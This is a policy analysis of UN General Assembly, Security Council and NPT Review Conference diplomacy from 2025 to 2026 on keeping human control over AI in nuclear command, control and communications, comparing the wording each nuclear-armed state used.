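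Talks among nuclear-armed states do not rule out discussion in the General Assembly. Russia's own word "primarily" leaves room for other states. The United States and China had agreed on a sentence in private and published it, and the Assembly then quoted it in the preamble. Russia could have proposed a similar sentence to Washington, Beijing or all five nuclear-weapon States and argued that this was the better route. It mentioned no such proposal in its explanation, and unlike the three Western governments, India and Pakistan, it did not say that humans should decide on nuclear use. That omission does not mean Russia disagrees, since in 2021 it had accepted human control over autonomous weapons in general. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, lists the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states, rivalry and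 uneven commitments as limits on what the resolution can achieve.

### Secrecy, and objections that pull apart

China praised the draft more than any other nuclear-armed state did. Its delegate said the draft's principles and its aim of reducing nuclear risk contained "commendable elements". But China objected that some paragraphs overemphasized the security risks of military AI and touched on sensitive issues such as nuclear command, control and communications. It said the text therefore failed to address the legitimate concerns of all parties, "particularly nuclear weapon states".

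Mexico could have addressed the complaint about emphasis by redrafting. But the subject of the resolution was nuclear command, control and communications, so if China finds that subject too sensitive for an Assembly text, no redraft would have satisfied it.

China's comments on another draft may help explain this. On 30 October it explained its opposition to parts of the Japanese resolution on nuclear disarmament, including paragraphs on transparency. It argued that nuclear-weapon States differ in the size of their forces, their policies and their security environments, so others should accept that they will also differ in how open they are. It said transparency measures should be voluntary and suit national conditions. A state with a smaller arsenal has reason to argue this, because knowing where its command posts are or how quickly it can react could help a stronger rival disarm it.

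But Mexico had largely accepted those terms by making the reports voluntary and adding an exemption for national security. This may be why China abstained here but voted against the Japanese paragraphs.

China's delegate referred to "people-centered" military AI and said China had always kept its nuclear weapons absolutely safe, reliable and controllable. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also uses "people-centered" to describe its general approach to military AI. China did not repeat the Lima affirmation, although the Assembly quoted it in the text under discussion. That affirmation was clearer than either "people-centered" or "controllable". A government could put people at the centre in some sense and still let software decide what they see. "Controllable" is more relevant, but it does not specify who controls the weapons.

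Pakistan also said the resolution does not account for differences in how nuclear-armed states publish or share sensitive information about their command systems. The exemption for national security also covers this concern, and on a strict reading the request to publish does not apply to Pakistan.

Pakistan's delegate told the committee that the country had voted for both the paragraph on AI's flaws and the paragraph on returning to the subject in 2026, but the official list records it as voting for the first and abstaining on the second. The transcript may be wrong, or the delegation may have pressed the wrong button, since the chair had reminded delegations that afternoon how to register a corrected vote. If the delegate's account reflects what Pakistan intended, then one nuclear-armed state did want the Assembly to continue the discussion.

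Mexico would have found it very hard to meet all these objections. France, Britain and the United States wanted the text to say more about benefits, China wanted less about risk, and Pakistan wanted additional risks covered. A paragraph on the advantages of AI in warning systems might have softened some Western opposition but annoyed Egypt, a supporter that already thought the text too weak. If Mexico had covered AI in conventional forces, it might have won over Pakistan but reinforced China's complaint about the emphasis on risk. Russia objected to the timing and the forum, so changes to the wording could not have resolved its objections.

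### The American objection to the companion resolution

The United States used much harsher language about a different text, the general resolution on AI in the military domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea first introduced in 2024 and brought back in 2025. The two resolutions went through the same committee within days of each other, so American objections to one are easy to mistake for objections to the other.

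| | Resolution on nuclear command | Companion resolution on military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Mexico | Netherlands and South Korea |
| Subject | AI in nuclear command, control and communications | Military AI in general |
| Nuclear-armed states against | United States, Russia, France, United Kingdom, Israel, North Korea | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea |
| Reason the United States gave | Too little about AI's benefits | A step towards global control of AI |
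| Follow-up in 2026 | Return to the Assembly's agenda | Three-day informal exchange in Geneva |

The committee approved the companion resolution by 163 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions, according to Bjertén and Varella, while Klare gives 166 votes in favour. The United States, which had voted for the previous year's version, voted against this one. Its *Explanation of vote* leaves little doubt that the reason was a change of policy in Washington. The Trump administration said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology and American forces. It added that letting the UN decide the direction of AI would hold back innovation and amount to a "gross violation of national sovereignty".

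This is a slippery-slope argument, and its strength depends on how likely each step is to lead to the next. The first steps have been taken. The Assembly asked for a report on military AI in 2024 and arranged the Geneva exchange in 2025, and Guterres wanted a dedicated process open to all states. A government that dislikes this direction could sensibly object early, before habits and expectations form.

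Three days of informal talks are very far from control over American soldiers. The General Assembly can only make recommendations, and no treaty could bind the United States unless it chose to join. The Dutch delegate who introduced the draft did not seem to be preparing to centralise anything. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate acknowledged that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still working out their national approaches.

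The United States also called itself the "gold standard" for the use of AI, citing its early policy on autonomy in weapons and its ethical principles for military AI, and offered to discuss the subject outside the UN. Much of the earlier diplomacy on military AI did take place outside the UN, but the offer is weaker for nuclear command because the United States had removed the nuclear clause from its own declaration on military AI in 2023.

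India (2025) handled its disagreement with the companion resolution differently, voting for it but abstaining on two paragraphs. It abstained because it does not accept that international human rights law creates obligations in armed conflict, where it holds that humanitarian law applies.

The warning about a global regime may also have influenced the American vote on the nuclear resolution, since an administration opposed to "any and all" UN control of AI would probably not make an exception for its most secret command system. But the United States did not make that argument about the nuclear resolution. It joined France and Britain in a milder complaint about benefits, and neither ally voted against the companion resolution.

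## The Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference of 2026

Before the NPT's eleventh review conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, Russia was the only one of the five nuclear-weapon States with no known public promise of human control over the use of nuclear weapons. It made one in its report to the conference. The parties also tried to agree on joint wording about human control and AI, but the last draft no longer included the AI language, and the conference ended without an agreed final document.

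New START, the last treaty limiting the strategic nuclear arsenals of the United States and Russia, had expired in February. Twelve governments noted in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026) that this left no legally binding, verifiable agreement between nuclear-weapon States on the size of their arsenals.

### What the five nuclear-weapon States put in writing

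Governments report to the review conferences on how they are carrying out the treaty. Each government writes its own report, so no other party can block it or demand changes. According to the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, Russia, the United States and France addressed human control in their reports.

| State | 2026 national report | Last statement before that |
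|---|---|---|
| Russia | "Decisive human involvement and judgment" | None known about nuclear weapons |
| United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions | Three-state formula, October 2025 |
| France | Recalls the three-state formula of 2022 | Three-state formula, October 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Nothing in the fact sheet | Three-state formula, October 2025 |
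| China | Nothing in the fact sheet | White paper, November 2025 |

The most surprising report came from Russia, which claims to ensure "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict control by the country's top military and political leaders. The translation is from Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow*, a newsletter whose author knew of no earlier Russian statement of the kind and found this one encouraging. Russia also pointed out that under its doctrine only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons, and called its approach "an absolute constant" despite technological progress.

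Russia had objected for years to undefined terms in joint texts, including the phrase "forms and degree of human involvement". It has now used the word "involvement" in its own national report without defining it. This is less of a reversal than it looks, because Russia can interpret the words in its own report without agreeing on a definition with other states.

The sentence is broad, since "the field of nuclear weapons" could include warning and planning as well as launch, but Russia did not name any step at which a person must take part. A machine that launched missiles with nobody involved would clearly break the promise, but software that judged whether an attack was real might not, as long as the president still made the decision. It is also unclear whether a leader who switched on an automatic system in advance would count as decisively involved.

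Even so, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, had now publicly accepted that humans must at least make the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association calls this a "broad but loose consensus" and adds that the major nuclear-armed states are not discussing how to put it into practice.

#### The American sentence changes

The United States promised that it would "in all cases" keep a human "in the loop" when informing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use and when carrying them out. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation of existing policy, and the Trump administration probably meant it that way. But the wording differs from the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised a human in the loop "for all actions critical to" informing and executing those decisions.

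The 2026 wording drops the word "critical", so the government can no longer exempt a step by deciding that it was never critical. But it also drops "all actions". Suppose an attack warning passes through five programs and then one officer, who reads it to the president. The 2022 wording required a human for each critical action along the way. Under the 2026 wording, the officer alone might be enough, because a human is in the loop for informing the president. "In all cases" applies the promise to every decision about nuclear use rather than to every step leading up to one. The new sentence sounds firmer but could well be weaker, although the drafters may simply have wanted a shorter one.

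The term "in the loop" also leaves the human's role unclear. The US Department of Defense defined it in 2012 for weapons that need a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. That definition suits a drone, but a warning system does not select targets, so the definition gives little help with what a human must do when software is informing the president.

The United States told the conference that it had held a voluntary side event to discuss its national report, so other delegations had a chance to ask questions.

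#### France, Britain and China

France recalled the 2022 pledge in the section of its report that covers control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them, and the fact sheet records no addition to the pledge. The latest item the fact sheet lists for Britain is the Seoul blueprint of 2024, though Britain also repeated the formula with France and the United States in October 2025.

China's latest statement, a November 2025 white paper on arms control, calls for humans to bear "the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to remain under human control. The paper largely repeats China's 2021 position paper and is less specific about nuclear use than the 2024 Lima affirmation.

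Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 May, in the third week of the conference, and could have renewed the Lima affirmation there. According to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, Trump told reporters afterwards that they had discussed "denuclearization" and that he did not want to say anybody had committed to anything.

The five seem to have avoided the subject in their speeches. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026) names more than twenty delegations and groups that raised the risks of new technologies in the general debate, and none of the five is among them. The newsletter describes its summary as incomplete. France said it would concentrate on reducing strategic risks in the "P5 process", a dialogue the five have held since 2007. That dialogue would be a natural place to compare what each of them means by human control.

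India, which is not a party to the treaty, had addressed the subject on 24 February, when its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, spoke to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The Arms Control Association quotes him as saying that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) gives a narrower version, in which humans would take "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The first wording could also cover decisions to put the weapons on alert or move them. The narrower version matches what India had told the First Committee four months earlier.

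### What the other parties wanted

Most states that raised human control wanted more of it than the nuclear-weapon States had offered. The African Group and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, called for full and effective human control over nuclear weapons until their elimination. The Arab Group made a similar demand. Sri Lanka wanted "meaningful" human control at all times, explicitly including command, control and communications, and Thailand called AI in nuclear systems "a gamble humanity cannot afford". The members and signatories of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons asked for "full human control and oversight" over both command systems and delivery systems, a slightly wider demand than the one in resolution 80/23.

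The European Union asked for much less. On 30 April it called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and for Russia and others to make pledges like those of France, Britain, the United States and China.

Russia had arguably done so already. In its statement to the general debate, which ended on 29 April, it referred to its national report as submitted. Perhaps the EU had not read the report, or did not think the Russian sentence went far enough. EU officials may also have copied the request from an older text, since it begins "The Council calls on Russia", while the EU called itself "the EU" almost throughout its statement.

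The Holy See, a party to the treaty, gave the clearest account of why human control over the final decision is not enough. Its general statement argued that AI leaves less time for deliberation, and that opaque systems may hide the basis of "critical assessments" and so undermine accountable human judgement (Holy See, 2026). This supports human control over the information behind the decision as well as the decision itself. On 1 May the Holy See went further and backed efforts "to prohibit and regulate" the use of such technologies in relation to nuclear weapons. Few other delegations mentioned a prohibition. But the Holy See did not specify which uses it would prohibit and which it would regulate, so a government could not have acted on the request as it stood.

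WP.32, the working paper Japan published, contains even less about AI. Its twelve sponsors, the members of the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, listed eleven kinds of measure for reducing nuclear risk, including "minimizing vulnerabilities related to potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities". In the disarmament part of the paper, they did not mention AI or call for human control. They probably could not have agreed on anything more specific, since Mexico had written resolution 80/23 and six of the other sponsors had abstained on it.

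The paper does make some concrete requests about openness in general. The twelve wanted nuclear-weapon States to publish their doctrines, report using a standard form, and answer questions about their reports in dedicated meetings. They also wanted less entanglement between nuclear and conventional weapons. If somebody asked about AI, those steps would do more to clarify the promises about human control than another statement of principle would.

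Campaigners disagreed about how much the subject mattered. Before the conference, Reaching Critical Will urged nuclear-armed states to keep AI out of their command systems altogether. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a joint statement by dozens of organisations and experts, called for a freeze on strategic launchers and new disarmament negotiations but made no request about AI.

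### The AI language in the drafts

The conference president, Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a 13-page "zero draft" of the final document on 6 May, unusually early, to leave more time for negotiation. It included a call to maintain effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. According to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026), many states supported the call, but several thought the draft did too little about AI in nuclear command systems.

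Several delegations also wanted a requirement that nuclear-weapon States ensure effective human control over decisions on nuclear use. The draft already covered these decisions and more, but the requirement would have specified who was responsible for ensuring that control. A general call for human control, like the one in resolution 80/23, leaves that open.

Viet's 14-page first revision, on 13 May, included new wording in paragraph 60 on the risks of nuclear weapons and emerging technologies, "in particular artificial intelligence", so the states that wanted AI named had succeeded for the moment.

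The public record is much less complete after that. In the last week, some parties asked for the plenary to continue in private, and observers had to leave. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 7* (2026) covers that week's debate only as far as paragraph 14 of the draft.

Viet circulated another revision early on 21 May. He asked delegations to stop proposing improvements and decide whether they could accept the text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 8* (2026). The final version came the next day and was only eight pages long. The news service InDepthNews reported that it no longer included the language on AI in nuclear command and control, "which Russia alone had opposed in earlier drafts". Sethi and Samudra (2026) likewise wrote that proposals for human control over nuclear command "initially enjoyed unusually broad support".

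#### Was it only Russia?

The claim that Russia alone objected depends on InDepthNews's reporting, but it fits what Russia had argued in the First Committee. If so, Russia opposed a joint text on AI in nuclear command at the same conference where, in its own report, it promised human involvement. The two positions are compatible if Russia wants to keep control of the wording. In 2025 it had wanted nuclear-armed states to discuss the subject mainly among themselves, but most of the treaty's parties have no nuclear weapons.

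The other four may still have welcomed the passage's removal. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report that all five "worked together to methodically eliminate" more specific commitments to reduce the role and number of their weapons. For example, in the first revision, Viet had asked the United States and Russia to keep to the New START limits voluntarily until they negotiated a replacement. In the final draft, the nuclear-weapon States only had to engage in "constructive dialogue".

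Once Russia had openly opposed the AI passage, any other government that disliked it did not need to do the same. Under the consensus rule, one determined objection was enough, and Viet was cutting the document by almost half to find a text everyone could accept.

Some evidence, however, suggests that the nuclear-weapon States could accept the sentence on human control. While the sessions were still open, they objected to other paragraphs. The United States called parts of the passage on the nuclear test ban "problematic", France refused to accept any reference to the 2017 ban treaty, and China criticised a paragraph on multilateral arms control. They could have objected to the sentence on human control then too, but the Arms Control Association's weekly accounts mention no such objection.

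France, Britain and the United States may therefore have been willing to accept a sentence on human control in May 2026, even though they had voted against resolution 80/23 the previous year. The sentence was easier to accept than the resolution because, as the association describes it, it covered control over nuclear weapons, while the Assembly's demand covers the whole command, control and communications system. A government could read the draft as applying only to launch.

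### Why the conference failed

A dispute over Iran ended the conference. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025 and 2026, and the war was still affecting the talks. Paragraph 15 of the final draft included the statement that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9* (2026) records that Viet had put the paragraph in brackets, which usually mark wording still in dispute in a diplomatic draft.

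Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that language and also objected that an earlier passage about the attacks on its facilities had been removed. On the evening of 22 May, Viet decided not to put the document forward. He told reporters that no single state had blocked consensus, because consensus had never existed. He called the wording on Iran "a very important reason" for the failure but acknowledged difficulties in other sections too.

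Other disputes had made agreement harder. Two paragraphs were removed in the final round, apparently because Russia objected. One was on North Korea's nuclear programme, and the other was on nuclear safety principles for Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia power plant, which Russian forces occupy. Their removal angered Japan, South Korea and several European states. Many countries without nuclear weapons were unhappy that the document did not commit the five nuclear-weapon states to urgent negotiations.

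None of these accounts lists AI as a cause of the failure, and it is unlikely to have been one. The AI language had already been removed, so Russia no longer had it to oppose, and no state is known to have made restoring it a condition of agreement. If the United States and Iran had settled their dispute that evening, the parties would have adopted a document that did not mention AI in nuclear command. Elbahtimy (2026) argues in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that Viet's early draft brought the parties remarkably close to agreement, but they were not close on AI.

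### What a failed draft is worth

A draft that the parties never adopt is not binding. It also doesn't record their views, because the president writes it and includes what he hopes they will accept. It is useful as evidence of the limits of agreement, and the wording he had to remove can be as informative as what he kept.

The previous conference, in 2022, also failed, but its last draft included a commitment on technology. According to *The Nuclear Order and Emerging Technologies*, the nuclear-weapon States were to study and reduce the weaknesses that "potentially disruptive new technologies" and cyber capabilities might create, and to refrain from related actions that could increase nuclear risks. Russia blocked the draft over Zaporizhzhia, so it could probably have accepted the commitment on technology.

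In 2026 the parties started with a stronger text than in 2022, which covered human control and later named AI, but they apparently finished with a weaker one. One explanation is that the older sentence, on "potentially disruptive new technologies", was so vague that no government had to change anything, while a passage on AI in nuclear command would have invited questions about particular systems. Another is that relations among the five nuclear-weapon states had worsened and the conference president was cutting everything he could.

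Diplomats reuse wording from failed drafts. In 2026, the twelve sponsors of WP.32 made almost the same request about "potentially disruptive new technologies" as an earlier unadopted document, but left out the request to refrain from risky actions. Reaching Critical Will advised delegations to take language on humanitarian consequences from the same document. Supporters of human control could return to Viet's first draft and argue that only Russia is known to have opposed the AI passage. The four other nuclear-weapon States could truthfully answer that they had never agreed to it.

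The most useful part of the final draft for AI may have been a commitment to hold "structured, in-person discussions" of the nuclear-weapon States' national reports at the next review conference. Other governments could have asked the United States what a human in the loop does while software is assessing an attack, or asked Russia which steps need "decisive" human involvement. The five nuclear-weapon States could have refused to answer, but only in front of the other parties. The proposal failed with the rest of the document. The next preparatory meeting is in 2028, and the next review conference is in 2031.

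## The UN meetings of September to December 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China disagreed in the UN Security Council over whether states should govern AI together. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of the American AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, briefed the Council on 23 September, as the Associated Press reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026). The American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI and shifting responsibility to international organisations, according to *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site CNews. China wanted restrictions and close cooperation for safety. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing view would help certain major powers keep their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony".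 President Trump told the UN that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay there.

CNews does not mention nuclear weapons, but its account of the meeting is short and second-hand, so other speakers may have raised them. A government's view of global AI governance does not reliably indicate its view of AI in nuclear command. China called for limits on AI in September, but the year before it had abstained on resolution 80/23, partly because it considered nuclear command too sensitive a subject. Its September call is less relevant here because China did not apply it to its own command system. The United States rejects UN control of AI, yet in its national report to the NPT review conference it promised to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

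### An incident channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China got on better in direct talks than in the Council. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In a statement the next day, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", the Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

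Neither government is known to have included nuclear command in the scope of the talks, or to have used the summit to reaffirm the sentence on human control that Biden and Xi agreed to in 2024. Officials could still raise the subject, since it would be hard to discuss very advanced AI for long without discussing its military uses.

The incident channel could matter more than the dialogue, depending on what counts as an incident. If the term covers only civilian events, such as a commercial model breaking into a company's network, the channel has little to do with nuclear risk. If it also covers faults in military software, one government could use it to tell the other that a strange radar reading or an unexpected aircraft movement came from a malfunction.

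In their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their missile warning systems detected unidentified objects or if they saw signs of interference with those systems, when either could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar promise between the United States and China would apply if an intruder corrupted an AI model used for missile warning, without requiring either side to explain how its software works.

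This would be difficult because a government would have to admit to the country it suspected of attacking that its own warning system was giving confusing readings. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do this in the middle of the Cold War, so it isn't impossible. It requires a channel that reaches military officers quickly, and a line between technology officials might not.

### What the nuclear-armed states said in October

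The First Committee opened its general debate in New York on 8 October, with Nepal in the chair. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, listed nuclear danger and new technologies, including AI, among the main threats to peace, according to VietnamPlus's *Việt Nam kêu gọi tăng cường đối thoại giải trừ quân bị*. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who had presided over the failed NPT review conference in May, asked nuclear-armed states to talk more about reducing nuclear risk and called for more multilateral dialogue on AI. VietnamPlus reports these as two separate requests, although his first draft in May had called for human control over nuclear weapons.

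The debate on nuclear weapons followed a week later. China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, spoke on Friday 16 October. According to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026), he urged the "relevant" nuclear-weapon States to give up deterrence policies based on winning a nuclear war and on using nuclear weapons first. He defended the moratorium on nuclear tests and repeated China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. He also criticised a country without nuclear weapons, plainly Japan, for its stocks of plutonium. The report does not mention AI. Because Xinhua is China's state news agency, the omission suggests that Beijing did not want to emphasise AI, though Li may have made remarks about it that the agency left out.

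Israel and North Korea, the two nuclear-armed states that have made no known promise of human control, do not seem to have made one at these meetings. PressAfrik's *Désarmement nucléaire*, a summary of the UN's own account of the debate, records no statement about AI from either country. It reports that Israel refused to attend a conference on a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East, calling the process unrealistic, and that North Korea argued that denuclearisation should start with the withdrawal of American nuclear weapons deployed abroad.

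Five other nuclear-armed states made their latest known statements on human control before the session. Russia, the United States and France made theirs in their reports to the review conference, and Britain and Pakistan made theirs in October 2025. None of the five is known to have withdrawn or changed its position during the session.

### India's "real questions"

On 19 October, at the committee's 13th meeting, India's Manish Tewari said that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Tewari was stating the government's position, although he sits in parliament for Congress, an opposition party. The Tribune's *Universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable* notes that India's UN mission publicised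 his remarks.

| | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Occasion | Explaining an abstention on resolution 80/23 | Prepared statement on nuclear weapons |
| AI in nuclear command | "A very complex subject" with possible benefits | "Raises real questions" |
| Who decides on nuclear use | Humans would | Humans should |
| Attack warning, assessment and planning | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in press reports |

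The clearest change is in India's tone. A year earlier it had warned against stigmatising a whole technology and suggested that AI might improve nuclear command. This time it said there was a problem, though it could easily have left the subject out of its speech. In the quoted sentences, it did not complain about unclear concepts or mention benefits.

The change from "would" to "should" is harder to interpret. "Humans would decide" describes what India itself will do, while "should" expresses a rule for every country with nuclear weapons and is a weaker promise about India's own conduct. The 2025 wording comes from an automatic transcript and the drafters may not have weighed the difference, so the verb alone is weak evidence. In February, India's foreign secretary had also described the position as something that will happen, which suggests that the government still means it as a promise.

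India has not changed its position on scope. Tewari spoke only about the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the UN General Assembly's demand covered the whole command system. India could repeat Tewari's sentence every year and keep abstaining without contradicting itself.

Some press coverage makes the statement sound stronger than it was. The Tribune's headline, *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans, not AI*, changes "should" to "must". News India Times says India supports "human-in-the-loop" control, but the sentences it quotes from Tewari do not contain that term. A reader who relied on the headline could conclude that India had adopted the American promise, which also covers the information that reaches the president.

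#### Why no first use makes warning software less dangerous

India's promise never to use nuclear weapons first may do more to limit the danger from AI than its sentence on human decisions. Suppose a warning program in a country that has made this promise wrongly reports incoming missiles. If the country's policy is to wait until a nuclear weapon has exploded before retaliating, the mistake leads to an alert but no launch, because no explosion follows. If its policy is to retaliate on warning, the leader may order a strike in response to an attack that never happened, and the country would then have used nuclear weapons first while believing it had kept its promise.

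For both China and India, a no-first-use promise therefore protects against a false alarm only if the government also waits for physical evidence of an attack. This may also help explain why both have been content with promises about the launch decision alone, since a state that plans to absorb a first strike depends less on its warning system. However, outsiders have to trust that the government will wait, and faster sensors and better software give it the ability to launch without waiting.

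Tewari said that India was ready to turn its no-first-use promise into a multilateral legal arrangement. He also asked for support for a resolution on reducing nuclear danger that India has put to the committee since 1998. In it, India calls on states to take weapons off "hair-trigger" alert and to stop aiming them at targets, so that nobody uses one by accident. If crews need several hours to prepare a missile, officers have time to call a radar station and find out that the software was wrong.

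India could easily use this resolution to follow up on its words. It writes the text, and a sentence on human decisions would fit the subject, which is accidental nuclear use. The press reports of Tewari's speech do not connect the resolution with AI. If India did add such a sentence, the other nuclear-armed states would have to vote on a version of human control written by a fellow nuclear power, and they could hardly dismiss it as coming from states with no knowledge of nuclear command.

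### Did anyone bring the resolution back?

When the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, it put the subject on its provisional agenda for autumn 2026. This allowed Mexico and its co-sponsors to submit a new draft but did not require them to, and it is unclear whether they did. There is no known vote on a follow-up resolution, and so there are no known explanations of vote from the nuclear-armed states.

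Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports the First Committee's vote on Japan's annual disarmament text, and Arab News' *Three Pakistan-backed UN arms control resolutions pass amid Indian, Israeli opposition* covers three texts from Pakistan. Neither mentions a draft on AI in nuclear command. This is weak evidence that there wasn't one, because the two reports cover only four drafts, and the committee adopted 63 in 2025, according to the United Nations. A late-November CNews article about disagreements over AI at the UN cited the September Security Council meeting as an example, rather than any First Committee vote. This is slightly stronger but still weak evidence that no such vote took place.

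Mexico would have had decent reasons to wait. The Assembly had made its demand only a year before, and none of the governments that opposed it had said a new version would change its mind. The United States had asked sponsors to stop submitting nuclear resolutions every year. VietnamPlus reports that the president of the Assembly also urged the committee on 8 October to work more efficiently and trim its business. But the Assembly had reserved a place for the subject at this session only, so it could drop off the agenda without a new text or a procedural decision. In that case, the platform for further talks that Mennesson and Harjani saw as the resolution's main achievement would have lasted one year.

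The sponsors' problem with any new text is that the demands most likely to win over nuclear-armed states would also change least. Three possible versions show this:

| What a new text might demand | Nuclear-armed states whose own statements already match | What software could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear use | United States, Russia, China, France, United Kingdom, India, Pakistan | Judge warnings, rank options, send orders |
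| Humans also take part in informing and carrying out the decision | United States, France, United Kingdom | Any step the government considers minor |
| Humans control and oversee the whole command system, as in 2025 | None clearly | Depends on what "oversight" means |

Russia might argue that its vaguer promise of "decisive" human involvement puts it in the second row too.

Seven governments would have contradicted their own statements by voting against a text limited to the launch decision. But such a text would also have lowered the Assembly's demand to what those governments already say they do. Mexico could have avoided choosing by keeping the wider demand, adding a separate paragraph on the launch decision, and asking for a vote on that paragraph alone. If all seven had voted for the paragraph, it would have been the first UN vote in which nuclear-armed states supported human control,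 even if they had then rejected the resolution as a whole.

### The votes that are known

The committee approved Japan's text on abolishing nuclear weapons by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions, Jiji Press reported on 27 October. China, Russia and North Korea voted against it, along with Iran. The United States and France abstained, although both had opposed the AI resolution a year earlier. This looks odd at first, because a nuclear power would be expected to object more to abolishing nuclear weapons than to keeping them under human control.

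This is probably because the Japanese text was easier for them to accept. Its sponsor is an American ally, it has passed 33 years in a row, and it calls on the nuclear-weapon States to carry out disarmament obligations they accepted long ago under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Resolution 80/23, by contrast, introduced a standard for how they run their own command systems. If so, Mexico's text may have met resistance partly because it was so specific, and a vaguer one would have met less.

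The full Assembly was expected to adopt the Japanese resolution in early December, according to UA.News' *UN Committee Supports Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* (2026). Any follow-up on AI in nuclear command that passed the committee would also have needed an Assembly vote.

In 2025 Pakistan objected that resolution 80/23 did not cover AI in conventional forces, where mistakes could set off a nuclear war. One remedy would be for India and Pakistan to agree on rules for such AI, such as a warning before either side sends autonomous drones near the border. In early November 2026, the committee approved a Pakistani resolution on regional control of conventional arms by 180 votes to 2, with India and Israel against. A second Pakistani resolution, on regional confidence-building measures, passed without a vote, and India has shown no objection to it in principle. An exchange of warnings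 about military AI would fit more naturally under the second resolution than the first.

In a related argument during the nuclear debate, Nakamitsu's deputy, Adedeji Ebo, said that governments had negotiated confidence-building measures in periods of extreme instability, and that this proved such measures can work in the hardest conditions. The Soviet–American hotline of 1963, for example, was set up within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. But that crisis had frightened the leaders of both countries into wanting a hotline. No government has yet admitted to a comparable scare over AI in a nuclear warning system.

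### Russia's preferred forums

Russia had called resolution 80/23 premature, partly because states had no agreed definition of AI. In November 2026 the Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, nevertheless approved Russia's own AI resolution. The 13-point text covers human rights and developing countries' access to AI, and expressly excludes military uses. North Korea co-sponsored it, and China and India voted in favour, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026).

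A UN committee approved the AI governance draft by 79 votes to 57. Russian reports give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, gives 47. The United States and the European Union had objected to the draft.

States still had no agreed definition of AI in 2026, so Russia evidently does not think that one is always necessary. It could fairly answer that a promise about nuclear weapons needs precise terms in a way that principles for sharing technology do not. Still, four of the nuclear-armed states that declined to support resolution 80/23 (Russia, China, India and North Korea) were willing to have the UN discuss AI once the text left out armed forces.

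Russia has long preferred to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's members ended a week-long conference there on 21 November by promising to continue talks on a possible accord within two years. About 100 countries had backed regulation of weapons that operate with little or no human oversight, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Guterres had wanted a binding treaty finished before the end of 2026.

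The convention does not cover nuclear weapons, but the delay could help Russia oppose a nuclear text. Russia argued in 2025 that the Assembly should not prejudge other talks on military AI that were still far from producing results. Those talks now have up to two more years to run, so Russia can use the same argument until late 2028. Campaigners put much of the blame for the slow progress on Russia itself.

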